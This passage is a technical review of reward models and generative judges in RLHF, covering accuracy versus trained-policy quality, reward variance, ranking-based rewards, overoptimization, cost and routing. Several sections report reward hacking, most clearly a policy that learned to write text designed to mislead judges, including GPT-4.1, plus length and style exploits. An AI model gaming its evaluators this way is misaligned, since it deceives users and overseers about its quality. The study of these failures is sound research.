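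Wang and colleagues suspect that scalar models overfit. They argue that the ranking loss gives a scalar model such a strong signal that it fits the training pairs too closely, while a judge has the harder task of reading an instruction and two responses in one text. The loss can't be the main difference, since the answer-only judge learns from nearly the same loss. The harder input could be the main difference, and it would explain why the judge does worse on familiar material and better elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues didn't test its effect separately.

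Written reasoning can't explain GRAM's results, because neither baseline uses it. It does seem to matter for unfamiliar reasoning problems, as the 87.2% and 70.8% in Mahan and colleagues' experiment suggest. Much of the ability to judge through reasoning is present before any training on preferences. Their base model scored 60.6% on RewardBench when asked for only a letter and 75.2% when allowed to reason first. A reasoning judge can build on that ability, while a scalar model has to learn to judge from the preference pairs.

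How well a judge handles unfamiliar material also depends on where the reasoning in its training examples comes from. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge on post-rationalizations, which were written by a model that had already been given the correct verdict. This judge matched the STaR-DPO judge on familiar material but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect it had learned to imitate reasoning unlike its own and couldn't do so on new questions.

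Their other results only partly support this. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning did poorly, scoring 70.5% on RewardBench. Another judge, trained first on GPT-4's reasoning and then on its own, improved from 69.6% to 78.3%. But when the initial reasoning came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the later rounds lowered the score from 77.1% to 63.4%.

The benefit might also come from the extra computation that writing allows. If so, gains should be large on problems that need many steps and small elsewhere, and DeepSeek's results partly fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-GRM's judgements longer mainly on reasoning questions, while its judgements about safety became slightly shorter. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at far greater length, scored 95.6 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8, but only 73.3 on safety,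 where DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.0. However, the two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, and the researchers tested R1 on only 300 questions.

Extra steps also help only if the model can carry them out correctly. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that a generative judge's performance is closely related to how well its base model reasons, especially in mathematics and coding. That would explain why DeepSeek-GRM, built on Gemma-2-27B, did no better than guessing when it judged programs, even though it wrote critiques of them.

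A scalar model can learn some difficult checks without generating text. Razin and colleagues trained one to tell whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. It was right 98.0% of the time on new networks, although these were the same kind of puzzle as its training data.

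## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

A fixed test measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses collected in advance. During training, the policy generates the responses and keeps shifting them toward whatever the judge rewards, so an error that hardly affects the test score can affect more and more responses.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses initially end with a compliment to the user, and a judge is accurate except that it adds 0.5 to the score of any such response. Few test pairs would contain one, so the judge's accuracy would barely drop. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so about 60% of its responses would end with one.

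Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only selects among a fixed policy's responses. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several samples. They concluded that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, because the result also depends on the training set-up. They advise developers to copy the top-scoring reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

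Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 different reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference evaluator. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how much the policy improved stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

A generative judge's accuracy is also only weakly related to the quality of the policy it trains. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained against it averaged 57.6 over eight tests, slightly less than the 58.1 with the untrained judge. When verdicts counted as correct only if their reasons were also sound, the correlations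 were above 0.92, though they were calculated from only a handful of judges.

Better tests may close some of the gap between a judge's test score and the quality of the model it trains. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts the quality of trained policies much better than other benchmarks do.

### The gaps between scores

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while the speed of training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes one of two responses, each half the time. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the better response's logit is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), where p is that response's probability, r₁ is its score and r₂ is the other response's score. If one reward model gives scores of 1 and −1, the gradient is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If another gives 0.1 and −0.1, the gradient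 is 0.05, although both models rank the responses correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, built a theory around this effect. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two sampled responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

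In the example, the variance is 1 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second. The team proved that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance. Reducing the variance 100-fold therefore makes this lower bound about 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

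They also proved, for a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with one that misorders almost every pair is fast. The inaccurate model can work because it scores one very good response much higher than all the others, and how it orders the others has little effect on the policy.

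To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several scalar reward models, with ArmoRM as the reference evaluator. Some of the reward models were trained on the policy's own responses and others on responses in UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model that should train the policy slowly, by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

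| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

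The version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

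For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the policy's quality didn't improve as much.

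GRPO removes part of this problem, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes any uniform shrinking of the gaps between scores. But it can't recover differences between responses to which the judge gave the same score.

A policy can also get stuck on mediocre responses. In the simplest case Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is about −0.82, so the push is 0.162 towards the mediocre response and 0.0018 towards the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time, and switching to the best one would then raise its average reward by only about 0.2.

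If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one, so an error that lowers accuracy can speed up training. Something similar happened in an experiment that trained a policy to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Either reward tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy at the start.

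### Rewards built from rankings

All of these results concern scalar rewards. A reasoning judge has a different difficulty in measuring gaps between responses. Its written analysis usually settles the verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to rate single responses and found that only 11.7% of its probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Such a judge separates good responses from bad ones but hardly distinguishes between two good ones.

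The paper, from August 2026, compares a scalar model and a reasoning judge, both built on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both were trained on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, and the judge was also trained on the dataset's written explanations. The judge was clearly better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, sampling eight responses to each prompt.

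The first reward tested was the judge's probability that a response beats a reference response written by the current policy. The policy trained with this reward scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval2, where an AI evaluator compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. The policy trained with the scalar model scored 30.5, so little of the judge's advantage in ranking carried over to the policy. When the judge gave its probabilities without written reasoning, they were less extreme, and the score rose to 32.4.

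Wang and colleagues then discarded the probabilities and had the judge compare the policy's responses with each other. Each response earns a reward for every other response it beats:

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,], \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

If response A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the four responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins and get rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

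Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to all three. The plain count treats the cycle as a three-way tie, because A, B and C each have two wins and so get a reward of 0.2. D gets 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for D.

With voting, the judge compares each pair eight times, and a further step breaks the cycle by dropping the weakest preference. If A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3, this step keeps the two large majorities, which place A above C, and ignores the narrow vote for C. The order becomes A, B, C, D, with the same rewards as in the first case, and C's advantage drops from +0.58 to −0.45. Ignoring the vote for C is sensible if the cycle was noise, but it discards a real preference if the three responses excel at different things. Omitting the cycle-breaking step lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by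 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

When four responses are compared with each other and there are no cycles, they always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are nearly equal or very different. The researchers' claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another is therefore doubtful in this case. Their second method, which counts wins against eight fixed responses from a reference policy, captures these differences better. If A and B beat seven and six of the fixed responses while C and D beat two and one, the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, which preserves the large gap between B and C.

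| Reward for the policy | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Judge's probability | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 37.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Wins against fixed responses | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
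| Wins against fixed responses, 8 votes | 37.5 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 48.4 |

Both ranking methods clearly beat the scalar model on open-ended chat, but Wang and colleagues never sorted the responses by scalar score and rewarded them by rank, which would have been easy. Evenly spaced rewards might have helped the scalar model just as much. The experiment therefore shows that rewards based on this judge's rankings work better than rewards based on its probabilities, but not that a generative judge is better than a scalar model for training.

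The ranking methods' gain over probabilities doesn't seem to come from additional judging. When the probability-based methods used as many judgements as the ranking methods, their policies scored 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. The researchers left the scalar model out of this comparison because repeating its judgement adds nothing, but ranking its scores would need no repetition.

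The two chat scores in the table also come from AI evaluators. GPT-5 made the final comparisons for AlpacaEval2, so part of the gain may come from the judge and GPT-5 favoring similar responses. The gains are smaller on MMLU-Redux and MATH-500, which have answer keys. On MMLU-Redux, reinforcement learning with plain win counts slightly lowered the policy's score, from 55.4 to 54.4.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

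DPO only needs to know which of two responses is better, so a judge can train a policy without its verdicts being converted into numbers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO to compare reasoning judges with answer-only judges in creative writing.

The data come from LitBench, a collection of pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as better. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to serve as the reference evaluator. It outputs only a verdict, and its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 21,800 story pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

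The answer-only judges learned by imitating these labels, and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judge did on the fixed test. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training the judge on its own successful reasoning (STaR) brought it to only 60.7%.

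The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the judges of other sizes to train only a 4-billion-parameter policy. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. For each pair of policies, the table gives the difference between their highest ratings.

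| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the policy trained by the answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 |

The less accurate judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five settings, the 95% interval for the lead is above zero. These intervals reflect uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not variation between training runs, and each setting has only one run of each kind.

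Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 over the last 140 steps, while the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but ratings that move in opposite directions are a sign of overoptimization. Larger policies peaked sooner under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the largest and near step 460 for the two smallest.

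A separate experiment used one reasoning judge at different points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. Because this comparison holds the format and training method fixed, it shows more clearly that a slightly more accurate judge can train a worse policy.

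Accuracy still helps somewhat. Policies reached higher peak performance with trained judges than with untrained ones, and a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the largest answer-only judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The training method changed along with the format, so the results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO, which rewards only the verdict, may produce reasoning that works on the training stories but fails on the policy's new ones. The study includes no scalar model, so it can't support a claim that scalar models train better policies than generative ones.

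The ratings also depend on the reference evaluator, an answer-only Qwen3 model like the judges that performed better. As a check, the researchers had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings. It picked the story from the policy trained by the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. The count was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges.

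Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line. A person would notice this after reading ten of them, but the evaluator can't detect it because it compares stories for one prompt at a time.

### Policies that fool the evaluator as well

Experiments on overoptimization have used reference evaluators in place of people since at least 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied scalar reward models and found that the training score keeps rising while the reference score rises and then falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the same design to generative judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), and their result seems to contradict the one from creative writing.

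The reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. Qwen3 judges learned to predict these scores, either directly or after reasoning. Three policies then trained against the judges with GRPO. The reward was the average score weighted by the judge's probabilities. For example, a 60% probability on 8 and 40% on 7 gave a reward of 7.6.

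All the answer-only judges led to overoptimization. Larger judges delayed it, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. The reference evaluator's ratings kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges, especially quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs. All of them followed the same strategy, which was to write text designed to mislead a judge rather than help the user. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated this 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of the creative writing prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark. Adding warnings to the reference evaluator's instructions did not stop the strategy.

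A rising reference score therefore does not prove quality. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have reported that reasoning judges resist overoptimization.

Agreement with the reference evaluator, where 100 is perfect, gave little warning of any of this:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only with written criteria, 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
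| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, first trained on the evaluator's reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The third row helps reconcile the two studies. The reasoning judges in the creative writing experiment were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues also saw such judges fail. Reasoning judges kept the reference score rising only after they had learned to imitate the evaluator's reasoning.

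In both studies, the winning judges also resembled the evaluator. In one, both gave only verdicts, while in the other the evaluator reasoned and the winning judges had copied its reasoning. A judge that resembles the evaluator may share its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those weaknesses will score well with both. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but didn't test it. If this is what happened, neither study shows which kind of judge trains a model whose responses people would prefer.

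### What policies exploit

Any reward model can teach a policy to write longer answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF runs in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave higher scores to longer outputs, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Training with the larger model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test. But reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably lead to better results in chat.

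A reward model's length bias can be hard to see on its training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses experiments on DPO, where the trained policy is also an implicit reward model. Its rewards were weakly related to length on the training pairs but strongly related on the policy's own responses. Even with an explicit length penalty, length explained 19 to 37% of the variation in reward in 11 of 12 settings.

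A reward model's bias toward long answers can also leave its accuracy unchanged. Suppose the better of two answers deserves 2 points and the other 1, and the reward model adds a point to the better answer because it is longer. The order is still right, so measured accuracy doesn't change, but the gap has doubled and the policy learns to write longer answers. Length is at least easy to measure, so developers can estimate its effect and subtract it from the score. That correction assumes that length is unrelated to true quality, which is false when a question needs a long answer.

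Style is harder to correct for. The judges in the study by Lai and colleagues often gave unsound reasons even when their verdicts were right, so written reasoning may not help, even though it lets a judge state that formatting is irrelevant. The shared opening line in the creative writing experiment shows that an answer-only judge can also reward formulaic writing.

The order of presentation affects only judges that read responses together, not pointwise scalar models. Wang and colleagues put the responses in random order. If a judge always preferred the first response, this would turn its bias into random noise in the rankings. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled out, so the policy would have learned nothing from such a judge. Their method needs twice as many judgements but keeps out more of the noise.

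The same team tried to make a reasoning judge more consistent by giving it a bonus when it was right in both orders, but the bonus had practically no effect. It doubled the reward for all the correct verdicts in a group, and GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 therefore become +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 do.

Generative judges are also vulnerable because they read their instructions and the response as one text. A policy can write something that the judge mistakes for part of the task, as happened with GPT-4.1. A scalar model usually has no written instructions to confuse with the response, but it may still overrate strange text, and it gives no written explanation that might reveal the problem.

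A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own writing. None of these experiments measures that preference directly, but some designs limit its effect more than others. In the creative writing study, the policies, the judges, the reference evaluator and the final checking model were all versions of Qwen3, so a shared preference could affect every comparison. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose a reference evaluator from outside the Qwen3 family. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Qwen2.5 policy and the Llama judges, and win counts still outperformed the scalar model on AlpacaEval2, by 33.2 to 27.8, so a Llama judge's preference for Llama's writing can't explain the whole advantage.

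## What generated reasoning costs and what it buys

A reasoning judge may write hundreds of words before each verdict, and reinforcement learning needs new verdicts at every training step. Suppose a step has 128 prompts with eight responses each. A scalar model makes 1,024 passes, one per response. If a pairwise judge instead compares each response with eight fixed ones and votes eight times on each comparison, as in the most thorough version of *RRC* by Wang and colleagues, it makes 1,024 × 8 × 8 = 65,536 judgements. At 500 tokens each, these come to about 33 million generated tokens per step.

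Many judges write more than that. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

*SeekJudge* (2026), a paper on judges for agents that operate computers, gives public prices of $0.20 per million tokens generated and $0.04 per million tokens read for models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. At these prices, generating the 33 million tokens would cost about $6.55, and reading the pairs would add about $2.62 if each input has 1,000 tokens. The scalar model would read 1,024 inputs of 600 tokens for about 2.5 cents. Over 500 steps, the total would be roughly $4,600 for the generative model and $12 for the scalar model.

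A less thorough design is much cheaper. Comparing each pair of the eight responses once takes 28 judgements per prompt, or 3,584 per step, and the generated tokens cost about $0.36. In *RRC*, the more thorough design used 18 times as many judgements and improved the policy's scores by only 1.1 to 2.8 points on the four tests.

Time can matter more than money, because policy training has to wait for the rewards. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA say reasoning judges are about 100 times slower than scalar models, so they trained only one. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the same 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give a verdict immediately and 27 seconds when it reasoned first. Eight votes run in parallel need not take much longer than one, but they require more hardware. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledge that the inefficiency of generative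 reward models hinders their large-scale use in online reinforcement learning.

### What voting adds

A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so repeating its judgement adds nothing. A reasoning judge's verdict can vary between attempts, and taking a majority vote reduces its random errors but reinforces its consistent mistakes. If the judge is right 70% of the time on some pair, and its attempts are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. On a pair where it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

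DeepSeek-GRM's average over its benchmarks rises with more judgements, and rises further when the meta reward model filters out the half it trusts least:

| Judgements per case | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The gain looks larger than it is because a single random sample is a weak starting point. With greedy decoding, where the judge always writes the most probable next token, one judgement already scores 69.9, and a plain vote among 32 judgements scores only 1.1 points higher. The filter is more useful, since the single judgement it picked from the 32 scored 71.5, higher than the vote of all 32.

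Other judges gained less. Eight votes raised the conventional pairwise judge from 67.0 to 67.6, and the model that writes a critique before a scalar score from 68.5 to 68.8. That model's critiques varied a lot, but its scores hardly changed.

Voting can also substitute for a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes raised the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM's score from 86.0 to 88.5, about level with a 671-billion-parameter version. But the larger version was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison favors voting.

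These gains are similar to those Mahan and colleagues got in 2024 with 32 votes, which added about 4 to 5 points on RewardBench, 1.6 on UltraFeedback and 4.6 on UltraInteract.

A model that outputs numbers can benefit from sampling if its designers build randomness into it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that produces a score by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. By default, the model draws 32 scores for each response and combines them.

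### Sending the uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Many comparisons are easy, so a developer can reserve reasoning for the hard ones. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast pairwise classifier on 6,766 preference pairs and used DeepSeek-R1 as the slow judge.

The classifier can be uncertain because people would disagree about a pair or because the pair is unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues route on unfamiliarity alone, since a stronger judge can't settle a real difference in taste. Their classifier estimates it from the distance between a pair's internal representation and those of the training pairs. On RM-Bench, this worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random:

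| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time for unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 69% of the possible gain and took 53% as long as sending them all. The router reduces time by less than it reduces calls because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on the unfamiliar pairs.

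The benefit for a trained policy is less clear. The policy started at 24.5 on Arena-Hard and reached 28.1 with the classifier alone. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 29.8, while sending a similar share chosen at random brought it to 28.5. But a policy trained with 6.4% random routing scored 26.5, lower than with no routing, so differences of one or two points may be noise. Xu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every comparison, so the gain from doing that is unknown.

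### One model that decides when to reason

Wu and colleagues train a single model to judge both with and without reasoning. They first train a Qwen3 model to output A or B as its first token, using a Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty for giving probability to any other token. They call this mode scalar-style, though the model reads both responses and outputs only its answer. They then add the word "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to reason, and train the reasoning with GRPO. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

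The first stage also improves the reasoning. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 80.6 when it reasoned, compared with 84.2 with it.

In use, the model always produces the quick verdict first. Two measures of confidence then determine whether it reasons:

$$C_I = |P(A) - P(B)|, \qquad C_T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t} \log P(t).$$

C_I is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. The sum in C_T runs over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B, so C_T falls when the model gives more probability to irrelevant tokens. The threshold for each measure is its average value on training pairs that the model judged correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the C_I threshold is 0.642, which corresponds to probabilities of about 82% and 18%. The C_T threshold is 15.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 3.6 million for each irrelevant token.

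According to the paper, the model reasons only when both measures are below their thresholds. With the same thresholds, that rule should save at least as many tokens as either test alone. But on RewardBench the combined rule saved 39.1%, while C_I alone saved 57.7% and C_T alone saved 42.9%. The pattern is the same on the other benchmarks. The results fit better with a rule in which a low value on either measure triggers reasoning.

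| 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Combined | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Tokens saved by combining | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The combined model performs as well as reasoning about every pair, with 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less time. The saving is small where reasoning takes longest. On JudgeBench, the model accepted its quick verdict in only about a tenth of cases, and the average time per pair fell only from 32 seconds to 29.

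Reasoning also helps much more with some subjects than others. On RM-Bench, it raised accuracy by 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in coding, but by only 1.4 in safety and 1.2 in chat. A developer who mainly wants a judge of conversation or safety would therefore generate a lot of extra text for little gain in accuracy. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, from 62.6% to 61.9%.

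The confidence tests rarely accept a wrong verdict that reasoning would have corrected. Across the three benchmarks, the model accepted 5,687 quick verdicts, of which 214 were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of those 214.

A router that always picked the right mode would score 90.3 on JudgeBench, so Wu and colleagues see room for a better router. That score doesn't show that a real router could come close, because if two judges are right 65% and 72% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them is right about 90% of the time by chance.

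*CAMEL* uses a similar design with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a single test. The model reasons unless its first verdict has a probability of at least 99.3% (odds of e⁵, or 148 to 1). On the same three benchmarks, it averages 76.8 with quick verdicts alone, 82.9 when it always reasons, and 81.1 with the combination, so here skipping the reasoning when the model is confident lowers the average by 1.8 points.

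Zhu and colleagues also show that generating extra text helps little without suitable training. When they trained the base model only to imitate correct verdicts, letting it reason afterwards raised its average score from 76.0 to 76.4. They train *CAMEL* with reinforcement learning, starting it from each possible verdict in turn so that it learns to overturn wrong ones. They call this technique crucial, but a version trained without it scored 82.7 when it always reasoned, almost the same as *CAMEL*'s 82.9.

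### Computation in place of labels

Wu and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 preference pairs. It averages 77.6 without reasoning and 84.2 with it, and the gain required no additional labels. Skywork-Reward-V2's scalar model, built on the same Qwen3-8B base, was trained on 26 million pairs and averages 83.2 on these benchmarks without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have made up for having 1,300 times fewer training pairs.

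The small figure of 20,000 training pairs is partly misleading because it leaves out the work of labelling and selecting them. Skywork's 2024 preference dataset supplied 14,621 of the pairs, and collections of coding and mathematics pairs supplied 3,027 and 2,352 respectively. The paper doesn't report who labelled them. In the coding pairs, the worse answer is a deliberately altered version of a correct program, so the label follows from how the pair was made. The Skywork dataset is curated, and a cleaned version of it was also the starting point for Skywork-Reward-V2.

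The combined model's 1.1-point lead also comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it scores 87.9 to the scalar model's 82.6. The scalar model is slightly ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B averages 89.7 on the same three benchmarks, well above both models. Reasoning has made up for missing labels on one base model, but it hasn't matched the best result from a large dataset.

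Even where generated reasoning can substitute for labels, a developer pays for labels once but for reasoning at every judgement. After about 400 steps, the training run in the opening illustration would have needed 26 million written judgements, as many as there are pairs in Skywork's dataset. Reasoning is therefore better value for a judge used occasionally, for instance to compare finished models, than for one that scores every response during training.

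### Making the reasoning cheaper

Another option is distillation, which trains a faster model on a reasoning judge's outputs so that the judge does the compute-heavy work only once. In the simplest version, the judge labels pairs for training a scalar model. *RM-Distiller* (2026) criticizes this for treating the judge as a mere classifier. A label of A or B doesn't record how strongly the judge preferred the better response, and it makes no use of the judge's ability to write.

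*Z-Reward* (2026), which concerns generated images, passes on more information. The teacher, a reasoning model that can read images, works out a distribution over possible scores, and a student model learns to predict that distribution directly. If the teacher gives an image a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 3, the student learns both probabilities. The student writes no reasoning when it judges, so it takes little compute to run.

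Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, keep the intermediate steps but shorten them. Their model, LatentGRM, learns to replace roughly eight tokens of a written evaluation with one internal step. Each step is a weighted mixture of word vectors, which the model feeds back into itself in place of text. Where possible, the training method places the boundaries between steps at the ends of clauses and sentences, so that each step covers one complete point.

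The researchers compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes out its evaluations, using the same 8-billion-parameter base and the same 35,612 training examples. Both received criteria that another model wrote in advance. With five votes each, LatentGRM averaged 69.0 over eight tests and the writing judge 68.1, although most of that lead came from one test. LatentGRM needed about a ninth as many steps and, on the four timed tests, between a sixth and a seventh of the time. Adding random noise to each step makes its judgements vary, so it still benefits from voting, with five votes raising its average from 66.7 to 69.0.

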